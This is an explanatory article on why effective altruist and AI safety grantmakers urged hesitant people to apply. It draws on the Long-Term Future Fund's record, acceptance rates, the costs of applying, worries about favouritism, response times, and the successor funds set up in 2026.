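# Encouraging hesitant people to apply for effective altruist and AI safety grants

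## The invitation to apply and the funds behind it

Since about 2019, grantmakers in effective altruism and AI safety have repeatedly urged hesitant people to apply. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members also hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, which has led a good number of them to fund work on the risks of advanced AI. The grantmakers' advice is roughly that applying takes little effort, that many good candidates wrongly expect a refusal, and that anyone unsure should apply and let the funder decide. Not applying because one expects a refusal, when the funder might have said yes, is usually called self-rejection.

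Grantmakers were trying to lower the application bar, which is how promising a person should think their project is before applying. They did not promise to lower the funding bar, which is how good a project must look to grantmakers to receive money. A fund can consistently ask for twice as many applications and pay for no more of them than before.

The Long-Term Future Fund, the grantmaker that most strongly encouraged people to apply, could still turn down applications its managers considered good. In late 2020 the managers scored each application, counted 2.0 or above as good, and set the funding threshold at 2.5. One manager reported that the latest round had brought a record number of good applications, about 20 to 50 percent above the long-term trend, though scores from different rounds are hard to compare. The share of applications that were good had fallen at the same time. The fund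 would accept some extra weak applications to get more good ones, but the manager did not want outreach so indiscriminate that the team was overwhelmed with reviewing.

### The funders

EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs several donor-financed grant funds. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was its fund for longtermist work, mostly AI safety in later years. By EA Funds' count, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total from 2017 until the announcement of its closure in August 2026. The average grant was around $42,000, enough to pay one person for some months. The fund's managers were volunteers in 2020, and it continued to rely on people who spent most of their time on research or on running organisations. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that shared the LTFF's application system, pays for projects that support the effective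 altruism movement.

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder in this area. It has directed over a billion dollars from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It also supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's funding in 2022.

### What grantmakers told people

A large donation, more than any concern about hesitant applicants, prompted an early call for applications in February 2019. It had more than doubled what the Long-Term Future Fund could give away, to about $1.2 million, more than the fund had granted in its whole history. The fund's managers extended the deadline by a week, called applying that round "a particularly good idea" and asked readers to pass the form on. Until then the fund had mainly looked for requests between $10,000 and $100,000, for work such as a few months of research on an open problem in AI alignment,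 a few months learning a new field, or a year testing whether an idea could grow into an organisation. Now it would consider larger sums too, and one reply suggested that people who had already applied might resubmit with a bigger figure. Of all these invitations, this one came closest to a promise of more approvals, because the fund already had the new money.

The argument about hesitation came later, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund took questions from the public on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, from 4 to 7 December 2020. A reader asked which promising people tend not to apply. The reply first listed shy people. It explained that asking friends for money can go badly, and people feel the same awkwardness with funders, even though funders' job is to give money away. Effective altruists also worry about whether they are the best use of the money. The reply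 then listed people who wrongly assume they are not good enough, and encouraged them to apply even if they did not expect to get the grant.

The managers would go a long way to encourage someone to apply, but they still wanted an application. In another answer from the same days, a manager was reluctant to give money to people who had not applied. The form took little effort, so it seemed like a bad sign if someone still declined to fill it in after the fund had prompted them.

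Others held back because they believed in rules that did not exist. Shortly before a deadline of 7 March 2021, Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, gave them a list of things the funds could pay for that might surprise people, including academic scholarships, money to release a researcher from teaching, grants above $250,000, support for medium-sized organisations and longer funding relationships. Grantees could stay anonymous in the public reports. The LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund could also act between rounds, and Vollmer thought a project that needed money within three days to have a very large impact had a high chance of getting it. His advice to anyone unsure whether EA Funds could fund something was that "the best working hypothesis is that it can", apart from some legal constraints. Five years later, those constraints were among the reasons the LTFF's managers gave for stopping.

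Later in 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and LTFF manager, took the application bar about as low as it goes. Hubinger invited anyone with an idea for using money to help the long-term future, who was *not* planning to apply to any grantmaker, to send a private message. Several other managers at EA Funds joined the offer. Hubinger's reason was that many grants worth making never reached the fund, because people found the managers intimidating or did not realise the idea was fundable. Four kinds of request seemed both attractive and rare:

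- savings to make a career change into longtermist work affordable
- money to buy back time for someone already in a longtermist job
- support for a project the person might want to drop for another one partway through
- an ambitious plan costing far more than the LTFF's usual grants

According to a further clarification in the discussion that followed, EA Funds could fund essentially anyone, including people with another job, people without a degree and school pupils.

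Hubinger's list is better evidence than the general remarks about shyness, because a fund manager can see which kinds of request rarely arrive. A manager who says that good people stay away is partly guessing, since no grantmaker can count the applications that nobody sent. The list doesn't show how many of the missing requests would have met the funding bar.

### When applications were scarce, and when money was

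The advice made most sense when fundable projects were harder to find than money, which was broadly the LTFF's position around 2020 and 2021. Its managers said that the pool of applications limited them and that they would like to change this, but also that their own time limited how much they could seek out projects themselves.

Even then it was true only of small grants. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, explained in the December 2020 session that supporting three organisations at $500,000 a year each would use up almost the whole budget. Habryka also doubted that the team could check each year whether a growing organisation deserved such sums. Adam Gleave, a fellow manager, was more optimistic that the fund could grow into that role, but said that the bar tended to be higher for renewing a grant than for making a first one. The fund knowingly backed projects that would probably fail,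 and did not want to renew grants to those that had. The invitation was therefore most accurate for someone seeking a modest first grant, and much less accurate for someone who needed several years of salaries.

By 2023, money had become the constraint. The Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its future income, so it delayed roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had cleared its funding bar. The fund was trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which agreed to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million, over a six-month transition. The fund's managers expected to make several of the delayed grants after the fundraising, and warned that the funding bar would vary more from then on.

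In the discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), the fund still invited everyone with a relevant project to apply. Commenters asked whether applicants who were on hold knew it. One had just spoken to an applicant who did not, and another had applied at the end of April and heard nothing either way. The invitation looked the same as it had in 2021, but a good application was now much less likely to be funded, and a hesitant reader of the 2021 posts could not have known that.

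In 2026, expectations of funding rose again. EA Funds cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Ransohoff suggested that much of the early spending would go towards making the transition to advanced AI go well. At that scale, good uses for the money become scarcer than the money itself. EA Funds concluded that the field lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. Whether anyone founds one depends partly on how much it costs to try, and a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. This argument repeats the one from 2021, but applies it to founders instead of shy individuals.

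However, this money is only forecast, and it depends on one industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. Employees of those companies are the expected donors, and Chen suspects that much of the wealth of established funders, such as Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also depends on AI. If so, a crash would hit most of the field's funders at once. Applicants who read in 2026 that money will soon be plentiful have reason to be cautious, because the LTFF's position changed quickly between 2021 and 2023.

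### Who takes applications now

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is no longer an option for applicants. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* in August 2026. Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several ran large programmes. Parikh and the other managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them than grantmaking. Parikh doubted that a shortage of evaluation hours was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well in the field, and put more weight on noticing important ideas that others underrate.

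There was also friction with CEA. Some of the grants Parikh was keenest on went to individuals or for-profit companies, or touched on policy, and these took disproportionate time and carried legal or reputational risk for the host organisation. Over time Parikh began to limit which grants to consider at all. This somewhat qualifies Vollmer's 2021 assurance. The fund was flexible, but after some years Parikh no longer wanted to take on the extra work and risk that flexibility involved.

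The managers chose to close the fund instead of handing over its name because they saw its record as the product of particular people's judgement. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million as a seed grant for a successor. Open applications remained under consideration, and the managers also shared them with a new platform, Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed.

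The successor is the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), also part of EA Funds. Lowe Lundin leads it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project can apply at any time, and they don't need an introduction. The fund mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance, along with forecasting and efforts to bring people into the field. A small share of its money may go to questions such as the possible sentience of digital minds. It will fund work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI, so a pandemic researcher whose work doesn't involve AI will need to seek funding elsewhere, even if the LTFF might have supported it.

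Grants will typically stay below $150,000, and grants above $300,000 will be rare. The fund accepts that most will achieve little and that a few large successes must justify the rest, so people with odd or unproven ideas have reason to apply. It has roughly $1 million in seed funding so far, enough for forty grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, and Lundin's team is still raising money. TAIF expects billions of dollars to come into the field, but its own funding bar in the first months will depend on what donors give it.

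Lightcone Commons has more to distribute. Habryka expected funders to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round. He launched it in the summer of 2026 through Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it. Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and the LTFF offered about $2 million of its remaining balance. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's share because Habryka was involved in both Lightcone and the LTFF.

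At Lightcone Commons, evaluators and funders each rank projects themselves, instead of a committee voting on each one. Evaluators are people whose judgement funders may choose to trust. Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them, stopping when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders make the same kind of list, but can include evaluators as well as projects. When several parties want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose Anna is giving away $2 million in a round and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while Ben is giving away $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. Anna pays about $66,700 of the first $100,000 and Ben pays about $33,300. Ben then pays the last $50,000 alone.

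No participant can block another's grant, so an applicant needs only one well-financed evaluator to like the project, whatever the others think of it. However, evaluators don't have to read every application. A screening team reads each one as it arrives and gives it star ratings, and evaluators may then keep to the subjects they know.

The form has four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and practical details. Individuals, companies and nonprofits may apply from almost any country, though Habryka warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applying takes a few minutes and applicants can keep editing afterwards. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the organisers of that earlier programme expected an application to take one to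 two hours, and held weekly video calls where people prone to overthinking could fill in the form together. The newer form is easier for people who procrastinate, but it may be harder for shy people, because every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can read an application by default, and any of them may say publicly that the person applied.

Direct grantors are individuals who receive a budget from a funder and can spend it on their own authority between rounds. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round refills the grantor's budget. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) sensed a return to the freewheeling habits of 2022. That year, the Future Fund, financed by the crypto exchange FTX, gave individuals budgets in a similar way shortly before the exchange collapsed. Young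 asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make things go better this time.

Lightcone Commons' front page, *The commons without the tragedy*, goes further than any earlier invitation by stating that "Applications are optional." Evaluators may recommend any organisation or private individual, and Lightcone has imported live applications from the LTFF and from two other funding sites, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This approach contrasts with the view of the LTFF manager who in 2020 saw a missing application as a bad sign. But evaluators can only recommend people they have heard of, so the option helps those with a public record, and an unknown person who hesitates has as much reason to apply as before.

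Applications to some other programmes can also enter the same pool. *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, from Lightcone Commons, explains that people who apply through that fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the standard round. Applicants to the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, could tick a box to let the institute forward their proposal. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first-round grants and posted a report on them. People can now apply at any time, and applications that missed the first deadline of 23 August go into a later round.

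## Deciding whether to apply

A hesitant person can easily spend longer deciding whether to apply than filling in the form. *Don't think, just apply! (usually)*, an April 2022 post by Michael and Akash, starts from that observation and expands the funders' short invitations into a full argument. Most of the ideas came from Michael, who had sat on hiring committees and evaluated many grant applications. The post covers jobs, degrees and internships as well as grants.

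Michael and Akash wrote that a first application form often takes only 30 to 120 minutes. People are bad at predicting which applications will succeed, and it is usually easier to apply and find out than to guess. Michael applied for about 20 roles in 2019 and got two offers, both for jobs that had not looked like a good fit. One of the employers had changed its requirements to suit him. Applying also doesn't commit anyone to accepting. Most applications fail, so time spent deciding in advance whether to take an offer is mostly wasted. That decision can wait until there is an offer, or at least a work test lasting many hours. Evaluators might need ten minutes to mark a test that took the candidate two hours. Michael and Akash guessed that employers would welcome applications from anyone with at least a 2 percent chance of being a great fit and a 10 percent chance of accepting.

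Their rule of thumb was about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work and about 5 for someone who isn't. They admitted the numbers felt "pretty made up", since they came mostly from what Michael had done. They thought 50 would probably be too many.

The argument fits jobs better than grants. A job applicant answers questions that the employer has set, and puts in more time only after passing each stage. A grant applicant has to come up with the project, so a lot of the work comes before the first form. Michael partly conceded this in the comments, where he said that some people who applied to EA Funds clearly hadn't found out what kind of project it funds, and that this hurt their chances more than it would have hurt a job applicant's. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertises an application that takes less than an hour, for grants of $1,000 to $500,000.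 EA Funds' managers didn't want people to spend more than about two hours writing, but accepted that planning could take longer.

Even a short form can take a long time to fill in if the questions are big. One commenter said they probably wouldn't apply to Michael's employer because they didn't have a good answer to how to spend $10 million to improve the long-term future. The commenter argued that the more someone has thought about a question like that, the more daunting it is to answer in 45 minutes.

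### How good the odds need to be

An application is worth making if the chance of success times the value of success is greater than the cost of applying. The break-even probability is therefore

probability = cost ÷ value of success

The value of a grant to an applicant is how much better off they would be with it than with their next-best plan. This is usually far less than the amount of the grant, because the grantee has to do months of work for the money.

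The figures below are invented. They price an hour of the applicant's time at $40.

| What the applicant spends | Total cost | Break-even if success is worth $5,000 | Break-even if success is worth $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours on the form | $80 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 hours on the form, 20 hours of planning | $880 | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| The same, plus $500 for the cost of waiting | $1,380 | 27.6% | 6.9% |

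Michael and Akash's advice is clearly right for the first row. By the third row, it depends on the applicant's real chances and on how much the grant would change their life. It also depends heavily on which hours are counted. Applicants should count all 20 hours if they would drop the idea without funding, but none of them if they would plan the project anyway. Waiting costs money only if the applicant puts off something else, such as taking a job.

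A failed application can also bring benefits, which should be subtracted from the cost of applying. Michael and Akash mention evidence about one's fit for the work, though a single refusal gives very little, and the chance that evaluators will remember the applicant later. A commenter who hired for Open Philanthropy regularly searched its past applicants when trying to fill jobs elsewhere. One unsuccessful applicant got a think-tank post that way, which soon led to an influential role in the White House, though few people should count on a result like that. If an applicant valued such chances at $300, the break-even in the third row would fall from 27.6 to 21.6 percent for a grant worth $5,000.

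### What the odds were

The LTFF has published enough about its decisions for applicants to compare these thresholds with the real odds of being funded. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) covered January 2022 to April 2023, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covered the next eleven months. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, gave some further counts in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The figures for the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) come from *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Some of the reports also give an acceptance rate that excludes desk rejections, which are applications refused at first glance, typically because they are irrelevant to the fund.

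| Fund and period | All applications | Without desk rejections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 16% (34 of 211) | not given | *Reflections* |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% | Bergal and colleagues |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 30% (263 of 878) | not given | *Reflections* |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% (159 of 825) | 23.7% (159 of 672) | Zhang and colleagues |
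| EAIF, June 2023 to March 2024 | 18.4% (49 of 266) | 28.3% (49 of 173) | Zhang and colleagues |

The second and third rows cover nearly the same months but differ by seven points. Bergal and colleagues reported monthly averages of 69 applications in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, which imply a total of roughly 1,190. The fund paid 327 grants in that time, or about 28 percent of applications. The 37.4 percent figure presumably excludes withdrawn and pending applications, so 30 percent is the safer estimate for someone deciding whether to apply.

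All of these rates are far above 1.6 percent, but the average applicant's chance of success was only just above the 27.6 percent threshold in 2022 and fell below it a year later. At a 19.3 percent chance, a grant worth $5,000 to the applicant justifies spending up to $965 on the application, or about 24 hours at $40 an hour. If waiting costs $500, the limit falls to just under 12 hours.

Much of the fall came from the fund raising its funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants made earlier that year. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the following spring. At the height of the shortage, Zhang wrote *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* to show donors what their money might fund. A few months later, Zhang told donors to read the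 same examples as grants the fund would narrowly accept.

A low acceptance rate doesn't always mean a high bar. By one LTFF manager's account, the Future Fund accepted about 4 percent of its applications in 2022, although its bar was, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's in 2023. The two funds attracted different applicants, so the LTFF's rates are only a rough guide to its successors. Applicants learn more by comparing their project with others close to the funding bar. *The grant decision boundary* describes such cases, including a request for $40,000 towards a year of doctoral research on the security of advanced biotechnologies.

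### Whether good candidates rule themselves out

Average odds would be a poor guide for hesitant people if they hesitated for good reason. The grantmakers argue that many of them underestimate themselves, and most of the evidence for this comes from people who eventually applied. According to the Open Philanthropy commenter, candidates who got the job or reached the final stage often said they hadn't thought they were a strong fit and had applied only because a friend told them to. Evaluators remember these candidates better than those who applied at a friend's urging and failed at the first stage.

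There is slightly better evidence that people misjudge the odds. When an LTFF manager posted rough figures for 2023, about 196 grants from 911 applications, a prospective applicant replied that they would have guessed a success rate ten times lower. On the invented figures above, someone who expects a 2 percent chance should spend at most $100 on applying, while someone who expects 20 percent can spend $1,000, so a mistake of that size could keep a sensible person from applying. But this was one reader, and many others may have guessed well.

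In a comment on his post *EA Funds is more flexible than you might think* (2021), Jonas Vollmer wrote that some people who had repeatedly failed to get funding were vocal about it, which made funding look harder to get than it was and seemed to discourage others from starting things. He thought the reasons for a refusal were usually specific to the project and the person, and that the same person might succeed with a different project.

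In late 2020, after the LTFF had begun to advertise more, one of its managers reported a record number of good applications. The manager found the figures a bit hard to interpret, and good applications made up a smaller share of the total than before. Still, this is the closest thing to a test, and it suggests that some promising people had not been applying. Advertising reaches both people who rule themselves out and people who have never heard of the fund, so the increase may have come from either group.

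The longer record seems to give more support for encouraging people to apply. Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications to the LTFF roughly quadrupled while grants rose almost eightfold, so the acceptance rate nearly doubled. If the extra applicants had mostly been weak, the rate would probably have fallen. But several other things changed at the same time. The fund moved from three fixed rounds a year to rolling applications, which Bergal credited with bringing in projects that other funders never saw, and money was easier to get for much of 2022. To isolate the effect of self-rejection, a funder would have to encourage a random half of a group of hesitant people to apply and see how many of the extra applications cleared its bar.

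### What weak applications cost the funder

Some people hold back because they don't want to waste grantmakers' time. One commenter on Michael and Akash's post suggested doing at least 15 minutes of research before applying anywhere, to avoid flooding evaluators. Michael thought this worry did more harm than good. A clearly bad application takes very little time to reject, and a good one is worth reading even if the applicant may later withdraw, since a 75 percent chance of withdrawal only divides the expected value by four.

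The commenter replied that reading time was only part of the problem. When there are many applications, reviewers have less attention for the best ones, and any quick filter will reject some good ones by mistake. The commenter therefore thought people should not apply if they know of a decisive problem that no form would reveal, such as a reason they could never accept a grant.

The LTFF's figures give each of them some support. In the eleven months to March 2024 it desk-rejected 153 of 825 applications, and these presumably took little time, as Michael said. Another 513 got past the first look but ended without a grant, and these take more time because someone has to think about them. Most of the managers gave the fund between 3 and 10 hours a week, and Bergal wrote that its structure could not cope with the number of applications. She partly blamed herself, as the person most responsible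 for the increase.

Each application adds to the fund managers' work and makes other applicants wait longer. Even so, a hesitant person needn't stay away. Someone with a relevant project and a real 5 or 10 percent chance is the sort of applicant the managers had asked for, and if too many apply, the fund can hire more staff or stop advertising. Someone who hasn't checked what the fund pays for should hold back.

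Another commenter objected on moral grounds that taking a job at an effective altruist organisation might displace someone who needed the salary more and would drift out of the movement without it. Michael answered that the gap between the first and second choice is often large, that the runner-up frequently gets another good offer, and that some organisations hire nobody if no candidate is strong enough. For grants, the objection is strongest when money is short, because one award can then displace another, though even then only the funder can compare the two projects.

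### Whether it helps to know the grantmakers

The most serious reason for an outsider to hesitate is the suspicion that the money goes to the grantmakers' friends. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 in April of that year, and its managers' unusually candid explanations gave critics some evidence for it. One manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 for a researcher and disclosed that the two had co-founded a software company. Another, Matt Wage, supported two academics partly because people the managers trusted thought well of them.

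Applicants didn't need to know the grantmaker personally. Oliver Habryka recommended $28,000 for a project to give books to mathematics olympiad contestants, though he didn't know the applicant and had received no strong endorsement of him. Habryka called this the weakest part of the case, but was reassured that the applicant was coordinating with two teams that had run similar projects well. He also recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who had worked through mathematics textbooks in public on LessWrong and asked readers for criticism. Habryka doubted Turner's line of research and said he would probably not have recommended the grant without the support of researchers he trusted. Four years later he still disagreed with Turner's direction, but counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. A public record of work can evidently substitute for an introduction,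 though it takes much longer than two hours to build.

Peter Hurford raised the opposite danger in March 2021, commenting on Vollmer's post. He wrote that effective altruism had so few large donors that a person might be "straight up dead for funding" if one key individual disliked them. Bergal replied that the funds deliberately chose managers who had different views and trusted different experts, and that an application generally got funded if any one manager was really excited about it. Hurford had not known this and was glad to hear it.

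That was a good answer in 2021. By 2023, however, Bergal's *Reflections* described a fund in which most applications got an evaluation from only one manager and a second look from the chair. The rule about enthusiasm protects an applicant much less if the manager who would have been enthusiastic never sees the application. The rule still applied in contested cases. Zhang and colleagues describe a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The lead evaluator strongly supported the grant, and it passed on a vote even though two other managers who had studied it were unconvinced.

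Managers also had a reason to want to know applicants personally. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Zhang (writing as Linch, 2023) warned new donors that a well-known project may be unfunded because other grantmakers have already rejected it, sometimes for reasons they can't publish. In one of the anonymised examples, rumours led to an investigation that raised serious doubts about the applicant's integrity. In another, a scientist in a neighbouring field pointed out that a supposedly new line of research was common.

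Private knowledge can also mislead. Linch hesitated over one applicant because of minor warning signs, but another funder paid for the project without the same checks, and none of the worries came true. When commenters proposed a private channel for funders to share impressions, a commenter, Yellow, objected that a "whisper network" could let an acquaintance's opinion follow an applicant from funder to funder, when each funder should judge for itself. Linch agreed that funders should not pass on the mere fact that a proposal had missed the bar, but wanted them to share concerns about character and expert opinions that another funder might not think to seek. For applicants, this sharing is a small extra downside of applying that Michael and Akash left out. Caleb Parikh said that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had already been comparing notes semi-systematically for about a year.

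Some insiders thought the favouritism was real. A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), replying to Bergal in 2023, had decided not to return partly because they were sceptical of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. They wanted full-time staff, recruited from a wider pool. A grantmaker with a $200,000 budget for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mainly finances, urged charities outside the movement to apply and called the odds remarkably good, but warned that their own bar would be high for anyone they didn't already know. When the LTFF announced its closure in 2026 and sent much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a commenter predicted that many recipients would be "friends and former colleagues" of the people allocating it. The commenter thought this was unavoidable in such a small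 field, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

How much connections help is still unknown. The LTFF and the EAIF reported acceptance rates for all applicants together, so those rates can't show whether a stranger's chance was 18 percent or 5 percent. Separate rates would also be hard to interpret, because people who know the managers have often worked in the field for longer and have a better idea of what the managers want, so they might well succeed more often even under a fair process. A better comparison would have evaluators score projects of similar quality, from applicants with and without a personal connection, without seeing their names. That would be awkward for a fund whose managers openly base their decisions on the applicant as much as on the plan. On the invented figures above, a stranger with a 5 percent chance would still benefit from filling in a two-hour form for a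 project they have already planned, but spending 20 hours planning one just for the application would not be worthwhile unless the grant were worth well over $5,000 to them.

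## Sending the application and waiting for a decision

Grantmakers who wanted more applications also wanted them to be short. In October 2021 Michael Aird, then a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund and later the Michael of "Michael and Akash", wrote up the advice he had been sending applicants privately. He thought most of his fellow managers would agree with it, but it was not official policy.

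Aird repeated the funds' two-hour guideline for writing an application and said that polish didn't matter. Some successful applicants had spent ten minutes. People with a half-formed idea could send it anyway, say which questions were still open, and offer to elaborate. He compared this to sharing a rough document with one fund manager, which some people were happy to do even though they felt unready to apply. Managers would ask for more detail if they wanted it, and he thought they were unlikely to refuse a promising project just because a few points were unclear.

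Applicants could be just as open about money, naming several amounts and what each would pay for, such as $3,000 for a laptop and a further $10,000 for something more ambitious. The funds sometimes approved less than an applicant had requested and sometimes more, so Aird expected managers to answer a somewhat high request with a smaller offer, unless the figure was so large that it suggested poor judgement. Someone unsure whether an idea would work could propose a pilot, and someone without a settled idea could ask for a few weeks' pay to develop one.

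He also recommended applying to several funders and telling each about the others. He knew of one grantee whom the Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy both approved for different amounts, and the two funders then agreed how much each would pay. Anyone with a deadline should give the date and the reason for it, and Aird expected that managers could then usually decide within two weeks. A commenter suggested that people who kept putting off applying should draft the application now, because writing it would show them what they were hesitating about.

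Most of this advice still fits small, early-stage grants, and even some larger ones. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer, offered mostly grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Its first form should take under an hour for someone who already has a project idea. Naming several amounts particularly suits Lightcone Commons, where funders decide the maximum they would fund for each project. The advice about polish is less safe elsewhere. One experienced applicant understood that the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately treats the ability to fill in its detailed forms as a qualification.

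### Rolling applications or rounds

Aird could tell people to apply straight away because EA Funds had stopped using deadlines earlier in 2021. Until then, the Long-Term Future Fund had held three rounds a year and received around 50 applications in each. Asya Bergal, who pushed for the change and credited the idea to Ozzie Gooen, thought the change helped the fund reach projects that other funders missed because they either had fixed rounds or supported a narrower range of work.

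The change made the work harder for the managers, nearly all of whom had other jobs. With rounds, they could set aside a busy fortnight. Now each manager had to keep track of many separate deadlines and work more steadily, with no boss checking on them. Bergal thought the fund had gone from a place of lively argument to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

JJ Hepburn, who had run the nonprofit AI Safety Support on grants from the LTFF and others, wanted a return to funding rounds. In Hepburn's design, applications and donations open on the same day and both close 90 days later. The fund then has a fixed budget and a fixed set of projects to rank against each other. It no longer has to turn down a project in case a better one arrives next week, or delay an approval in the hope of a donation. It announces decisions on a set date, late enough that missing it would be embarrassing, and publishes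 the total requested beside the total granted, so applicants can see how far a lack of money explains the rejections. A deadline also helps people who procrastinate. Hepburn had probably applied more often to the Survival and Flourishing Fund than to the LTFF, mostly because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a deadline.

One reply was that a good share of the LTFF's most valuable grants needed a very quick answer. Some applications also take far longer to assess than others, so in a round the easy ones have to wait and the fund has to refuse hard ones that might have been good. Hepburn accepted that drawback and thought different funds should serve different needs. With a single form for everyone, a fund can't give any applicant a specific idea of when to expect an answer.

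Some funders now combine rounds with faster grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds, but individual grantors can first make quick "speculation grants" on their own authority. More than 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one, and applicants who get one hear within two weeks of the deadline. Someone who has heard nothing by then is therefore unlikely to be funded, although an evaluator can still add their project to the round. Lightcone Commons accepts applications at any time and aims for a round every three months, with direct grants for urgent cases, but the wait can still be long. Recommendations in its first round were due two months after the August deadline, so on the same schedule someone who applied just after a deadline would hear after about five months. Funders then have up to two more months to send the money.

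Funders that take rolling applications can also pause grantmaking. EA Funds did so for June and July while it was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism. An earlier announcement had said that evaluation would continue throughout the merger, but that requests sent after 9 May would not be processed until at least 1 August. In the discussion under *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June–31 July*, one reader said they had taken "processed" to mean only checks and payment. Someone who applied on 10 May could have waited twelve weeks before anyone started work on their application.

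### What funders promised

The table gives the response times that funders advertised.

| When | Funder | What applicants could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | EA Funds | A decision within six weeks, typically in three |
| 2023 | LTFF | A decision within eight weeks, typically in four |
| Early 2024 | EA Funds | An aim of two months for all and three weeks for most, with a warning that the funds were missing it |
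| By 2025 | Open Philanthropy, one programme | Most decisions within three months; three months or more for requests above $500,000 |
| 2026 | Astralis Foundation | A reply within four weeks, a final decision within eight |
| 2026 | Lightcone Commons | First-round recommendations two months after the deadline |
| 2026 | Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) | No figure |

EA Funds' response-time targets became longer and less firm over three years. When it launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in August 2026, it declined to publish a target until it was confident of meeting one. It warned that the first months would be slower while a new team settled in, and promised response-time figures in a later quarterly report. The first report was due before the end of 2026 but had apparently not come out by early December. Withholding a target is more honest than publishing one the staff might miss,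 but it leaves applicants with nothing to plan around. The fund's web page, *Transformative AI Fund*, still describes its funding as "fast".

### How long applicants waited

The LTFF's median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, one day longer than the four weeks it advertised as typical. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days.

In September 2023, a reader asked about delays during a public question session. Linchuan Zhang, who had just started working nearly full-time on the fund, said the median wait was about a month and the average about two months, and called this "obviously very bad". If half of applicants heard within 30 days and the average was 60, the slower half must have waited at least 90 days on average. A few extreme cases may explain much of that, but the fund was still telling everyone they would hear within eight weeks.

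A commenter, Ryan, pointed out that the average included many easy decisions, and that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after the deadline to get an update. He doubted that donors should build up the LTFF as an alternative to Open Philanthropy if it couldn't manage the basics. Zhang thought this was fair. Caleb Parikh disagreed, because he had heard similar complaints about every established funder in the field, and the LTFF had assessed more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff. An experienced nonprofit fundraiser guessed that two months was faster than about 80 percent of foundations. Parikh had a good defence against the charge that the LTFF was unusually slow, but Ryan mainly complained that it gave people the wrong date. Parikh and Zhang both agreed that the fund should do better on that.

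The managers gave several reasons for the delays. Applications had multiplied, and the managers had put some good ones on hold for lack of money and were trying to place others with different funders. A higher funding bar also made borderline cases harder to decide. Ryan replied that a surge lasting between eight months and two years was no longer temporary, and suggested automatic deadline reminders, which the fund already had. Zhang suspected that ignoring one deadline made it easier for a manager to ignore the next. Fixing the delays was one of the fund's top four priorities, but not the highest.

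Other funders could be slow too. Manifund, a funding site, waited about five months for a $90,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in a year when that fund was changing its process. In earlier years the wait had been two or three months.

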